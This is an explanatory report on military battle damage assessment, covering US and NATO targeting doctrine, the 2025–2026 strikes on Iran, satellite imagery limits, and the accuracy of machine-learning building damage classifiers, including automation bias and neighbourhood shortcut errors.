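# Machine-Supported Battle Damage Assessment and Automation Bias in Military Judgement

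## What battle damage assessment is and where people and machines can err

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is a military staff's estimate, after an attack, of the damage to the target, the functions the enemy has lost and the effect on the wider system the target belonged to. Commanders use it to decide whether to strike again, stop or send in ground forces. The practice developed in the First World War, when aircraft began to bomb places the attackers could not visit afterwards. Staffs then relied on what aircrews remembered and on a few photographs. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications now provide far more material than staffs can look through, and software does much of the first sorting.

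### The questions after a strike

At 2:15 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped a dozen 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant, a uranium facility under a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran. The same operation hit two other sites, Natanz and Isfahan. According to the Pentagon's account in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), the bombs destroyed Fordow and set back Iran's nuclear efforts by years. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more careful on the day of the strikes. He described "extremely severe damage" at all three sites and said the final assessment would take some time (*Pentagon says Iranian nuclear capabilities are 'devastated' after U.S. strikes*, OPB, 2025).

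Battle damage assessment takes time because the staff has several questions to answer and can settle few of them from a photograph. A satellite image can show holes in a mountainside but not the halls underneath. The staff needs to know what the bombs broke in those halls, whether the plant can still enrich uranium, and, if it can't, how long repairs would take. They also need to know whether Iran had already moved its enriched uranium, which would make the loss of the plant matter less. They must also determine whether the bombs worked as designed, whether they harmed anyone they should not have harmed, and whether the aircraft should go back.

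Over the next four days officials made statements about the strikes that mostly concerned different questions. Caine reported that the bombs had left the aircraft at the right speed, flown to their intended targets and functioned as designed, which is a finding about the bombs. The director of the CIA said that the strikes had severely damaged the nuclear programme. The director of national intelligence, whom ABC News (2025) also quoted, said that rebuilding would probably take years, which is an estimate of recuperation time (the time the enemy needs to restore or replace a lost function). A leaked early intelligence report had questioned the scale of the damage. According to Ynet's *Hegseth calls ‘highly successful’ Iran strike one of ‘most complex operations’*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held a briefing to counter it, where he said that the United States knew of no intelligence that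 Iran had moved the uranium. These statements could all be true without telling a commander whether the operation had succeeded, because a bomb can explode as designed in the wrong hall, and a stockpile can survive the destruction of a plant.

### Combat assessment in the targeting cycle

US doctrine gives each of these questions a place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual for choosing and attacking targets, divides the work into a cycle of six phases:

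1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent: the commander states what the operation is for and sets priorities.
2. Target development and prioritization: analysts study the enemy's systems and work out what effect, on which target, would serve those objectives.
3. Capabilities analysis: planners compare the weapons and other means that could produce the effect.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment: the commander approves targets, and subordinate headquarters match them with available forces.
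5. Mission planning and force execution: units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Combat assessment: the staff judges how effective the first five phases were.

The steps follow only a loose order. Some run at the same time, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe combat assessment as continuous. Combat assessment also depends heavily on the earlier phases. Lopez recounts that two officers of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in underground targets, had studied Fordow for 15 years before the strike. Any estimate of what the bombs damaged depends on what people like them knew about the layout.

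Combat assessment has four components. Battle damage assessment covers the harm to the target and to the enemy system around it. Collateral damage assessment documents the actual harm to civilians and civilian objects, rather than the harm planners forecast before the attack. Munitions effectiveness assessment evaluates whether the weapon, its fuze and the method of delivery worked, and identifies what to change next time. The re-attack recommendation is advice to the commander, based on the other three, about whether to strike the target again.

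Caine's remarks about bombs that functioned as designed belong to the munitions component. Such findings are good reason to expect damage, and for a buried target they may be among the best evidence available. But they are not observations of damage, and an estimate that mixes the two will seem more certain than it is.

Within battle damage assessment there are three levels:

- Physical damage assessment describes visible or measurable harm to parts of the target, such as a collapsed roof or a blocked tunnel.
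- Functional damage assessment estimates how far the target can still do its job, and how long the enemy would need to restore it. A radar with an intact dish and a dead generator has little physical damage and no function.
- Target system assessment asks what the loss does to the whole set of targets that together provide a capability. For Fordow that set includes Natanz, Isfahan and any uranium stored elsewhere.

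The levels of assessment differ in how much staff must infer. Staff can often see physical damage in an image, but they usually need other evidence, such as heat, traffic, radio emissions or an intercepted conversation, to judge whether a target still functions. To assess the state of a whole system, they need a theory of how its parts depend on one another.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which borrows the American definitions, treats battle damage assessment as mainly the job of intelligence staff. Operations staff lead the assessment of munitions, and certified analysts document collateral damage. Intelligence and operations staff jointly recommend whether to attack again, and the commander decides.

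Caine said after the Fordow strike that the intelligence community does battle damage assessment, not the joint force. This does not quite match the manual, which lists assessment among the duties of the J-2, the intelligence directorate of a joint headquarters. But the manual also lets a headquarters share assessment with outside partners, and the national agencies would probably matter most for a target such as a buried nuclear plant. Under both accounts, most of the people who estimate the damage did not fly the mission, which seems wise.

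### American and allied doctrine

This report uses the framework and terms of US doctrine from here on, because the United States has published its method most fully. The detailed rules are in *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Targeting School still teaches them to officers in its five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026).

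NATO's cycle also has six phases, but the last differs somewhat. NATO calls it simply "assessment" and ties it more explicitly to the whole campaign, including whether the adversary might reach its objectives first. Advice to strike again is called a "re-engagement recommendation", and the staff may also advise the commander to remove a target from the list because the desired effect already exists. NATO requires a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties as part of this phase.

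More fundamentally, the United States and NATO define "target" differently. For the United States, a target is something that performs a function for the enemy, so lost function is the natural measure of success. NATO's definition also includes people whose attitudes or behaviour the alliance wants to change, and the United States entered a formal reservation against it. Because a change in attitude leaves no physical damage, NATO tells its staffs to look for changes in behaviour. Britain uses the NATO text, which the government's page *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017) offers as guidance for commanders and staff. The NATO centre that carries out battle damage assessment for alliance operations is at RAF Molesworth in England.

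### Why analysts are short of time

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. That is about 31,000 days, so Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up. Maxar has since launched more satellites, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

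The figure fits damage assessment only loosely, because an analyst assessing a strike already has the coordinates, whereas one searching for unknown missile launchers may have to look everywhere. Analysts assessing damage are short of time for other reasons, one of which is the work of assembling the evidence. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

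The other cause is the pace of attack. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before. Somebody has to assess each site. At a modest twenty minutes per site, assessing 1,000 sites once would take 333 hours, or 42 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Many sites will need a second look once the smoke has cleared or repairs have begun. Software that speeds up strikes therefore adds to the assessment workload unless assessment becomes faster too.

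### What the software does

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of labels. In damage assessment, the input might be two images of the same building, taken before and after a strike, and the labels might be "undamaged", "damaged" and "destroyed". Developers build the classifier with machine learning rather than hand-written rules. They collect many image pairs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. For a new pair, the trained classifier computes a score for each label and typically outputs the label with the highest score.

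A classifier will label any pair of images, including one unlike everything in its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail when the setting differs meaningfully from the one they were trained for. A classifier trained on houses with fallen roofs could label a bunker "undamaged" because the only visible mark is the bomb's narrow entry hole. The data can also mislead because sensors cover some places better than others, enemies practise deception, and examples from real wars are scarce.

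A decision support system is the larger software that the staff uses. It analyses data and offers findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Such a system might combine classifier outputs with a map, the target list and written reports, show 40 struck sites, mark 31 as destroyed and propose the other nine for re-attack. An officer looking at that screen could easily forget that "destroyed" was originally a label for how a roof looked. A statement about physical damage has become one about function, and no one may have made that inference deliberately.

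CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models do not exist. Damage assessment involves both. Physics determines whether a blast would bring down a wall, but how soon the enemy will have the factory running again depends partly on what the enemy chooses to do, and better imagery removes only some of that uncertainty. Systems that include a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also give wrong answers in confident language with made-up justifications, which makes users more likely to accept them.

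### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error means following wrong advice. Suppose the software marks a missile store as destroyed because the roof is black with soot. The analyst has a later image of loaded trucks leaving the building but still passes the label on, so the commander takes the store off the target list.

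An omission error is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert. Suppose software monitors 60 damaged radar sites for signs of repair. At one site, the crew has put up a new antenna under netting, and the software doesn't flag it. The analyst would probably have noticed the netting in the image, but never opens it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine advice they should have followed. Suppose the software correctly detects that one span of a bridge has dropped by half a metre. The analyst remembers a false alarm from the week before, reports the bridge as intact and recommends another strike. A crew then risks their lives attacking a bridge that trucks already couldn't cross.

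Time pressure plausibly makes the first two errors more likely. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group that monitors civilian harm, an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind a computer-generated risk score and confirms it without reading the rest of the file. The story is fictional and concerns choosing a target rather than assessing damage, so it illustrates how such errors can happen but is not evidence of how often they do. CSIS is more optimistic, arguing that people still validate the labels and that the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. But its supporting figures measure speed and staffing, not how often analysts catch a wrong label. The effect on rigour depends largely on whether commanders use the time saved for checking or for more targets.

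A wrong assessment does not by itself prove automation bias. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 struck buildings correctly and an analyst working alone would get 80 right. If the analyst copies every label, they make ten commission errors but still do better than without the software. Their reliance was excessive only where they had evidence that should have exposed the mistake. If they had such evidence for six of the ten errors, a careful analyst could have got 96 right. An analyst who ignores the software out of distrust gets 80 right, ten fewer than by copying its labels, which is a loss due to algorithm aversion.

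## Before the strike: turning intent into things that can be observed

A staff can ruin an assessment before any aircraft takes off. If nobody has written down what the attack should change and by when, analysts will report whatever they can see afterwards, usually holes. Without photographs of the target from before the strike, they may not be able to tell which holes are new.

### From intent to a collection request

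In an invented example, a commander has to bring troop ships through a strait, and the crossing takes three days. An enemy airfield on the coast has twelve strike aircraft, a 3,000-metre runway and, beside it, a 2,000-metre taxiway that could serve as a spare runway. A loaded strike aircraft needs 1,500 metres to take off. The staff works down from the commander's purpose to specific things that sensors can detect.

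| Step | Airfield example |
|---|---|
| Commander's intent | The ships cross without suffering an air attack |
| Objective | The airfield launches no strike aircraft for 72 hours from 04:00 on Monday |
| Desired effect | No clear stretch of runway or taxiway reaches 1,500 metres |
| Task | Bomb the runway in two places and the taxiway in one |
| Measure of performance | How many of the three planned cuts lie where planned and span the full width |
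| Measure of effectiveness | Strike aircraft take-offs per day, compared with the two weeks before |
| Indicators | Filled craters, repair vehicles, aircraft moving towards the runway, control-tower radio traffic, radar tracks leaving the field |
| Collection request | A sharp image of the whole field every six hours from 06:00 on Monday; constant radar and radio watch until 04:00 on Thursday |

Staff use a measure of performance to judge whether their own side did the task as planned, and a measure of effectiveness to judge whether the enemy system changed and whether the attack caused the change. Both measures are based on individual observations, called indicators. The April 2026 edition of the ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment*, a manual shared by five US services, added an appendix on the two measures.

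The staff needs both, as the example shows. Suppose each crater is 20 metres wide. A single cut in the middle of the runway would leave two stretches of 1,490 metres, so a bomb that landed ten metres off would leave the enemy a usable runway. Two cuts, at 1,000 and 2,000 metres, leave no stretch longer than 990 metres. But if a repair crew fills either crater, the clear stretch grows to 1,990 metres and aircraft can fly again, although the measure of performance would still be three cuts out of three.

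To establish the cause, the staff needs a comparison. Say the airfield normally launches 14 strike aircraft a day and a similar field nearby launches ten. If the counts after the attack are zero and nine, the bombs are the likely explanation. If both fall to zero during a sandstorm, launches have stopped as the commander wanted, but they may resume when the storm clears.

The staff also has to decide in advance what would count as failure. In this case, failure is any strike aircraft taking off before 04:00 on Thursday, whatever the craters look like. A clear stretch of 1,500 metres is a warning that should prompt the staff to consider another attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Commander's Handbook* on assessment makes setting such thresholds a separate step. It matters to set them early because a staff that has just carried out a difficult raid will be tempted to call one take-off a minor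 exception.

A third possible result is "not known", and the collection schedule determines how often it occurs. If a crew needs eight hours to fill a crater, images taken six hours apart will show it at work at least once. With one image a day, the runway could be open for up to 16 hours before anyone noticed. Images alone would not be enough to assess the measure of effectiveness, because a take-off lasts under a minute and a satellite would have to pass at exactly the right moment, so the request also includes radar and radio.

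Even a perfect result at the airfield may not fulfil the intent. If the twelve aircraft flew to another base on Sunday night, the field will launch nothing for 72 hours but the ships may still come under attack, so somebody has to watch the other bases too.

### Measures that are easy to count

Staffs have long known that the easiest numbers to collect are poor measures of success. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) lists sorties flown (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), bombs dropped and days in combat as measures of very little use for judging attacks on enemy supply lines. According to the guide, General Norman Schwarzkopf said he had to use them in the 1991 Gulf War. Such measures are attractive because a headquarters has complete figures for its own flights by evening but cannot see the enemy's supplies.

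For the airfield, the equivalent would be "24 bombs dropped, 19 craters", but 19 craters in the grass wouldn't stop any aircraft from taking off. Take-offs per day is harder to measure but much closer to the intent. It would also reflect a success that the crater count misses, such as pilots staying on the ground because the fuel pumps no longer work.

The staff often cannot get the best measure and has to accept a substitute. In attacks on supply lines, the best measure is how much reaches the enemy's front, which the Air Force calls extremely difficult to measure. It suggests using the time a bridge or pass stays closed, or counting trucks with hidden roadside sensors, as the American Igloo White programme did in Vietnam. It says the number of trucks that aircrews report destroyed is probably the poorest measure. Crews can misjudge the damage, and the enemy may have trucks to spare.

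Percentages of damage can also understate a strike's effect. In an example from the same guide, bombs damage only 40 percent of one wing of a headquarters, but the headquarters can no longer command anyone because its communications equipment was in that wing. Image software makes such percentages more tempting to use, because it can count damaged roofs across a whole base in minutes.

### Choosing the sensors

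Each indicator needs a sensor that can detect it in time. Synthetic aperture radar, in the second row below, sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it receives along its flight path into an image as detailed as one from a much larger antenna. The times in the table are rough and assume the sensor is available and in range.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | How soon it arrives |
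|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | Craters, collapsed roofs, parked aircraft, repair crews | Anything at night, under cloud or smoke, indoors, or between passes | Minutes to hours after the pass |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Changes in shape and surface, day or night, through cloud | Fine detail; damage that leaves the outer shape intact | Usually hours after the pass |
| Infrared | Heat from engines, generators and fires | Cold equipment; objects as warm as their surroundings, often around dawn and dusk | Live from an aircraft, later from a satellite |
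| Drone video | Activity over hours, such as repairs or taxiing aircraft | Everything outside a narrow view; all of it if the enemy shoots the drone down | Live, if the data link holds |
| Weapon video | Where the weapon hit | Most of what happens after impact | Live, or when the aircraft lands |
| Intercepted signals | Whether radars, control towers and commanders are still active | Landlines, radio silence, staged messages | Live for radar signals; hours or days for speech that needs decoding or translation |
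| Reports from the ground | Damage indoors, casualties, what a building was for | What the witness couldn't see or prefers to hide | Minutes from friendly troops, days from agents |

Weapon video mostly serves the measure of performance and the munitions effectiveness assessment. In 1998 the Air Force already saw a need for other ways to check its bombs, because a crew no longer has to watch the target when the bomb steers itself after release. Signals and infrared are more useful for assessing function. The military weather text *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics* explains that a thermal camera depends on differences in the heat that objects give off, while a visible-light camera depends on differences in how they reflect light. A warm generator can therefore reveal that an apparently ruined building is still in use.

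According to 24tv.ua's *Спутниковая разведка за 15 минут*, Ukrainian troops at the front can order optical satellite images from Vantor (formerly Maxar) and have them on a tablet about 15 minutes after the satellite takes them, where delivery once took hours or days. The 15 minutes don't include the wait for a satellite to pass and for the cloud to clear.

Sharpness matters as much as speed. The optical satellites of Copernicus, the European Union's free Earth-observation programme, have a resolution of ten metres in their sharpest bands, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). At that resolution, a 20-metre crater is about two pixels across. Commercial satellites can provide half a metre per pixel, which makes the same crater 40 pixels across, enough to see whether someone has filled it. Copernicus's radar satellites can show significant changes over large areas, but they can't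 match the detail of commercial images, according to Geoawesome, a mapping website.

A strike on the Iranian airport of Iranshahr in July 2026 shows how the sources complement one another. Satellite images from 8 and 9 July showed about four points of impact, according to Al Jazeera's *إثر ضربة أمريكية.. صور أقمار صناعية ترصد أضرارا في مطار إيرانشهر بإيران*, but Iranian officials on the ground had to identify the damaged buildings as flight operations and the weather station. Al Jazeera inferred that flights could suffer even if the runway was still usable, a judgement about function that a count of craters would have missed. Still, no outsider could say whether the strike had succeeded, because the US statement on that night's roughly 90 targets mentioned neither the airport nor the aim of attacking it.

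Leonardo (1964), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Remote Sensors*, observed that other sensors could add something to even the best one. This remains true, but more sensors help only if they fail for different reasons, and a second optical satellite adds nothing when the same cloud blocks both.

### Missing baselines and late images

Comparing images from before and after a strike only works if the earlier ones exist. For the airfield, the staff would want:

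- sharp optical images from several days, the last as close to the attack as possible, to show old concrete patches and how many aircraft usually stand outside;
- radar images from the same orbit as the later ones, because a different viewing angle changes the echoes;
- infrared images from the same time of day;
- two weeks of take-off counts.

Without the optical images, an old patch could be mistaken for a freshly filled crater. If the last image before the attack is five days old and shows twelve aircraft, and the first one afterwards shows four, the other eight may have been destroyed and cleared away, or they may have left. No later analysis of those two images can determine which happened.

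Late images cause a different problem, because the enemy repairs or covers the damage. After the US strikes of June 2025, work to fill the craters at Natanz was under way before the end of the month, according to BBC News' *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites*. The Irish Examiner's *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as protest tensions rise* reported new roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan by late January 2026. The roofs block optical satellites' view of what is happening underneath.

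This limits any model that analyzes the images later. Suppose bombs made 100 craters and crews filled 30 of them, leaving no trace, before the first satellite passed. Even a perfect classifier would find only 70. Its output would correctly describe the state of the runways but undercount the bombs that hit them, so the same late image can be useful for measuring effectiveness but misleading for measuring performance. If someone labels those 30 places "undamaged" and uses them as training data, the next classifier also learns to treat bombed and repaired runway as undamaged.

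### The withheld images of Iran

An image can also exist but be unavailable. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company that often delivers images within hours, began delaying new images of the region, first by 96 hours and then by two weeks, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026). On 4 April the company told customers that it would withhold images from 9 March onward until the conflict ended, releasing individual images only for urgent needs or in the public interest.

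Planet said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite image providers. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted Planet's email, which described the withholding of images as voluntary. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Vantor had its own limits but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it.

The US military still had its own satellites, but outsiders lost much of their ability to check its account. Early in the war, commercial images had helped journalists document American strikes on civilian sites and had shown more damage to US bases than the administration had acknowledged, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Even with only the two-week delay, such images would have come too late for a question like the one about the airfield,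 because the first would have been released 11 days after the 72 hours were over.

Researchers turned to Europe's free radar data. MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* describes a map of probable damage across Iran and the Gulf, which the investigative group Bellingcat released on 7 April. But Bellingcat later found that Copernicus images of Gaza, Israel and some nearby areas had been arriving about 24 hours late since 28 March. In November the European Commission confirmed that it restricts some images but did not name the places.

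In early July Planet reopened its images of nearly 800 Iranian sites, about 250,000 pictures. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reports that Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC the damage was consistent with American and Israeli reports of a broad campaign. That supports the official account of what the strikes hit, but not of what they achieved. Because the satellites had kept taking pictures, analysts could also see runway craters around Bushehr and the later repair of some of them, according to Cedar News' *صور أقمار صناعية تكشف للمرة الأولى حجم الأضرار في المنشآت النووية والعسكرية*. Analysts could therefore check the physical damage, but up to four months late. In late November Planet had still only partly restored access to its images of the wider Middle East.

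The restriction was meant to keep Iran from using the images to attack American and allied forces. That is a serious concern, since a recent picture of a base helps an attacker as much as it helps a reporter. But the Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Iran had also bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch US bases, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors soon offered pictures of the places American firms had stopped showing. Unless the government has evidence it hasn't published, the restriction probably hindered journalists and aid organisations more than it hindered Iran.

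## Detecting physical damage with machine learning

Once images of a strike arrive, software can assess every building in them for damage within minutes. The best current programs do this well for disasters that resemble their training data, but much worse for new events. They also often miss a single damaged building in an otherwise intact street, which is what a precise strike tends to leave. Almost all the public evidence comes from disaster relief, where "BDA" means building damage assessment, so military staff have to consider whether each result would also hold for bomb damage.

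### From two images to one label per building

Most programs follow the same five steps:

1. Align the images from before and after. Satellites seldom take both from the same angle, so a building can appear to have moved. An error of five metres is ten pixels in a half-metre image, enough to compare a roof with the street beside it.
2. Find the structures. The program either takes building outlines from an existing map, such as the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, or traces them in the earlier image, where the buildings are still whole.
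3. Compare the two images at each place.
4. Assign a damage class. The program computes a probability for each class at each pixel.
5. Combine the pixels into one judgement per building, usually by averaging the probabilities inside the outline and choosing the highest.

Averaging can hide partial damage. Say a roof covers 100 pixels, and the program computes a 0.9 probability of damage at 30 of them and 0.1 at the other 70. The average is 0.34, so the program classifies the building as intact despite a hole in nearly a third of its roof.

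For the comparison, many programs use a Siamese encoder-decoder. "Siamese" means that one network, with one set of internal numbers, processes both images. An unchanged roof then produces nearly the same output twice, and a difference points to a change on the ground or in the light. Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, applied a network of this type to the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. It has three parts:

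- The encoder slides small filters over each image. Each filter computes how closely a spot matches some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of rubble. The encoder then shrinks the grid and repeats the process, so that later filters cover more ground in less detail. Halving a 1,024-pixel image five times leaves 32 cells per side, each covering 16 metres at half-metre resolution.
- The decoder enlarges the grid to its original size again. Direct links from the encoder, called skip connections, restore the fine detail.
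- A final layer takes the results for both dates and computes the class probabilities for each pixel.

During training on labelled image pairs, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's probabilities are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each pixel is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Training lowers the loss slightly with each batch of images. Risso and colleagues trained the network on their whole collection 30 times. Because they had only 6,310 labelled buildings, they also flipped, rotated, blurred and recoloured the images at random, which raised the network's score by about five points out of 100.

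### The training data: xBD and BRIGHT

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes the most widely used collection of labelled images. Carnegie Mellon University and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped build it for disaster relief rather than targeting. It holds satellite images from before and after 19 natural disasters, including hurricanes, fires and floods, with 850,736 building outlines. The counts for the damage classes add up to exactly half that number, so the total seems to include each building twice, once from the earlier image and once from the later one.

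Annotators gave each building one of four damage levels. Experts who checked random samples found that 2 to 3 percent of the labels were wrong and corrected them.

| Level | Visible signs | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No burn marks, flood water or structural damage | 313,033 |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, parts of the roof missing, cracks, or water around the building | 36,860 |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, or water or mud all around | 29,904 |
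| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |

Another 14,011 buildings have no level. In floods, the level depends largely on the water around a building rather than on the building itself.

xBD contains only optical images, which are useless under cloud or smoke. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHT*, therefore paired an optical image from before each event with a radar image from after it. Their collection covers 14 events, including explosions and armed conflict, at 0.3 to 1 metre per pixel, and has three classes: intact, damaged and destroyed. The pairing is realistic, because sharp radar images from before an event seldom exist. But it makes the comparison harder. An undamaged roof looks quite different to a camera and to a radar, so a simple difference between the two images no longer indicates change. The images were also hard to align, and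 experts had to match them by hand.

### Measuring accuracy when damage is rare

Take a town of 1,000 buildings, 20 of them damaged, and a program that produces these results:

| | Label "damaged" | Label "intact" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually damaged | 15 | 5 |
| Actually intact | 30 | 950 |

The program labels 965 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, an accuracy of 96.5 percent. That sounds excellent, but a program that labelled every building "intact" would reach 98 percent without finding any damage. Three other measures are more informative:

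- Precision is the share of damage reports that are correct: 15 of 45, or 33 percent.
- Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the program finds: 15 of 20, or 75 percent.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 46 percent. It is high only if both are high.

The false-positive rate is about 3 percent (30 of 980 intact buildings), but two out of three damage reports are false because intact buildings far outnumber damaged ones. For this reason, *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (2020) stresses the need for few false positives. The study maps destruction from the war in Syria and covers more than two million images of Aleppo.

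A model that labelled every classified building in xBD "no damage" would be right 76 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scored nine published models on xBD and found macro-F1 between 0.79 and 0.82. Five models for BRIGHT reached 0.74 to 0.79.

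Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, an October 2026 review by Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, found that researchers define the task in several inconsistent ways. Some classify whole image crops as damaged or not, others classify pixels, and others outline and classify each building. One group described its task as classifying buildings but trained and tested its model on pixels. Pixel scores give a large warehouse more weight than a small command post, so a program can score well even if it gets the important building wrong. The review also criticises ranking programs by a single overall score and proposes using several. Recall and precision per building would be a sensible minimum for a military buyer.

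### Events missing from the training data

Every new war differs from past disasters in its buildings, weapons and weather. In *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report on a competition that tested how well programs cope with such differences. Teams trained programs on an extended version of BRIGHT and then ran them on two 2025 disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The competition used mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and credits a program only for buildings it both outlines accurately and labels correctly. mAP values therefore tend to be lower than F1 values.

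In *Quantum-Grassmann-Plücker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Farahkhah, Lagap and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with tornadoes, training on two and testing on a third. Guo and colleagues tested three of their xBD models on the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

| Test | Measure | Familiar events | New events |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT competition, best score in each column | mAP | 0.513 | 0.182 |
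| BRIGHT competition, team that led on familiar events | mAP | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Tornadoes, best model | Macro-F1 | 0.645 | 0.527 |
| xBD models in İslahiye | Macro-F1 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.35–0.48 |

In İslahiye, one of the three models found only one of the 72 destroyed buildings, and the other two found just under a third. Scores on familiar events also poorly predicted which program would do best on new ones. In the BRIGHT competition, the correlation between the rankings on familiar and new events was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order.

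Local training can recover much of the loss. Ma, Selvakumaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Mamba-Based Multimodal Network for Multiscale Blast-Induced Rapid Structural Damage Assessment*, tested a network on the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut. With xBD training alone, its F1 score for damage was 1.39 percent. Training on 30 small images of the city raised the score to 84.81 percent, and adding a simulation of the blast raised it to 88.30. The 1.39 percent exaggerates the initial failure because it matches the harmonic mean of the scores for intact buildings (81 percent), destroyed ones (28) and damaged ones (0.47), and a single very low value greatly reduces a harmonic mean. The ordinary average of the three scores is 36 percent.

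The gain was smaller in Mariupol. Risso and colleagues took networks from the winning entry in the xBD competition and used three damage classes (none, moderate, and severe or destroyed). Without Ukrainian training data, the networks reached an average F1 of 38 to 47 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. After local training, the best reached 59 percent. Most of the improvement was in moderate damage, and two of the four networks got worse at severe damage. These scores may overstate the method's accuracy, since the researchers trained on three quarters of the mapped area and tested on the remaining quarter, using the same pair of images throughout.

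A staff could copy this approach by having analysts label the first few dozen sites by hand and then retraining the software to assess the rest. Retraining took about 13 minutes in Beirut, so the labelling would be the slow part. The labels would also have to be accurate, because the software would reproduce the analysts' mistakes across the whole city.

### Judging a building by its surroundings

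Fires and storms usually damage whole streets, so the state of a building's neighbours is a good clue to its own. A network can therefore score well by judging each building by its neighbours rather than by its own damage. Guo and colleagues tested whether their nine models do this.

Researchers sorted the 53,850 test buildings in the xBD dataset by how closely each building's damage level matched that of its neighbours within about 30 metres. Only 3.6 percent clearly differed from their neighbours. For buildings with the same damage level as at least three quarters of their neighbours, the models chose the right level 94 to 96 percent of the time. But they detected only 50 to 68 percent of the damaged buildings in mostly intact surroundings.

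Isolated damage might simply be harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the models on buildings moved to new surroundings. They cut 500 damaged buildings out of their images and pasted them, with every pixel unchanged, onto vacant ground among intact buildings. They also pasted 500 intact buildings onto vacant ground among damaged ones. They report results for seven of the nine models and leave out floods, where the surroundings are part of the definition of damage. The models still labelled only 11 to 23 percent of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and they changed the label of 73 to 87 percent of the moved intact buildings to damaged. When the researchers removed a building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still assigned damage to 56 to 89 percent of the empty plots.

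Pasting can leave visible edges that confuse a network, but edges alone are unlikely to make it label damaged buildings as intact and intact ones as damaged. A further test also suggests that the surroundings influenced the labels. When the researchers trained a classifier on tight crops showing little besides the building, moving the building barely affected the classifier's labels.

Even with tight crops, the classifier missed 38 to 46 percent of isolated destroyed buildings. A second cause is probably that such buildings are rare in the training data and may look different from the wide debris fields left by a disaster.

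The proposed remedy is a plug-in that adds two small classifiers to the existing model without changing it. One receives only the building and a narrow rim around it. The other also receives the surroundings, but half the time during training, the researchers swapped in the surroundings of another building from the same disaster and kept the correct label. They also showed this classifier the rare mismatched buildings five times as often. For each class, the plug-in multiplies the probabilities from the three models, then picks the class with the highest product.

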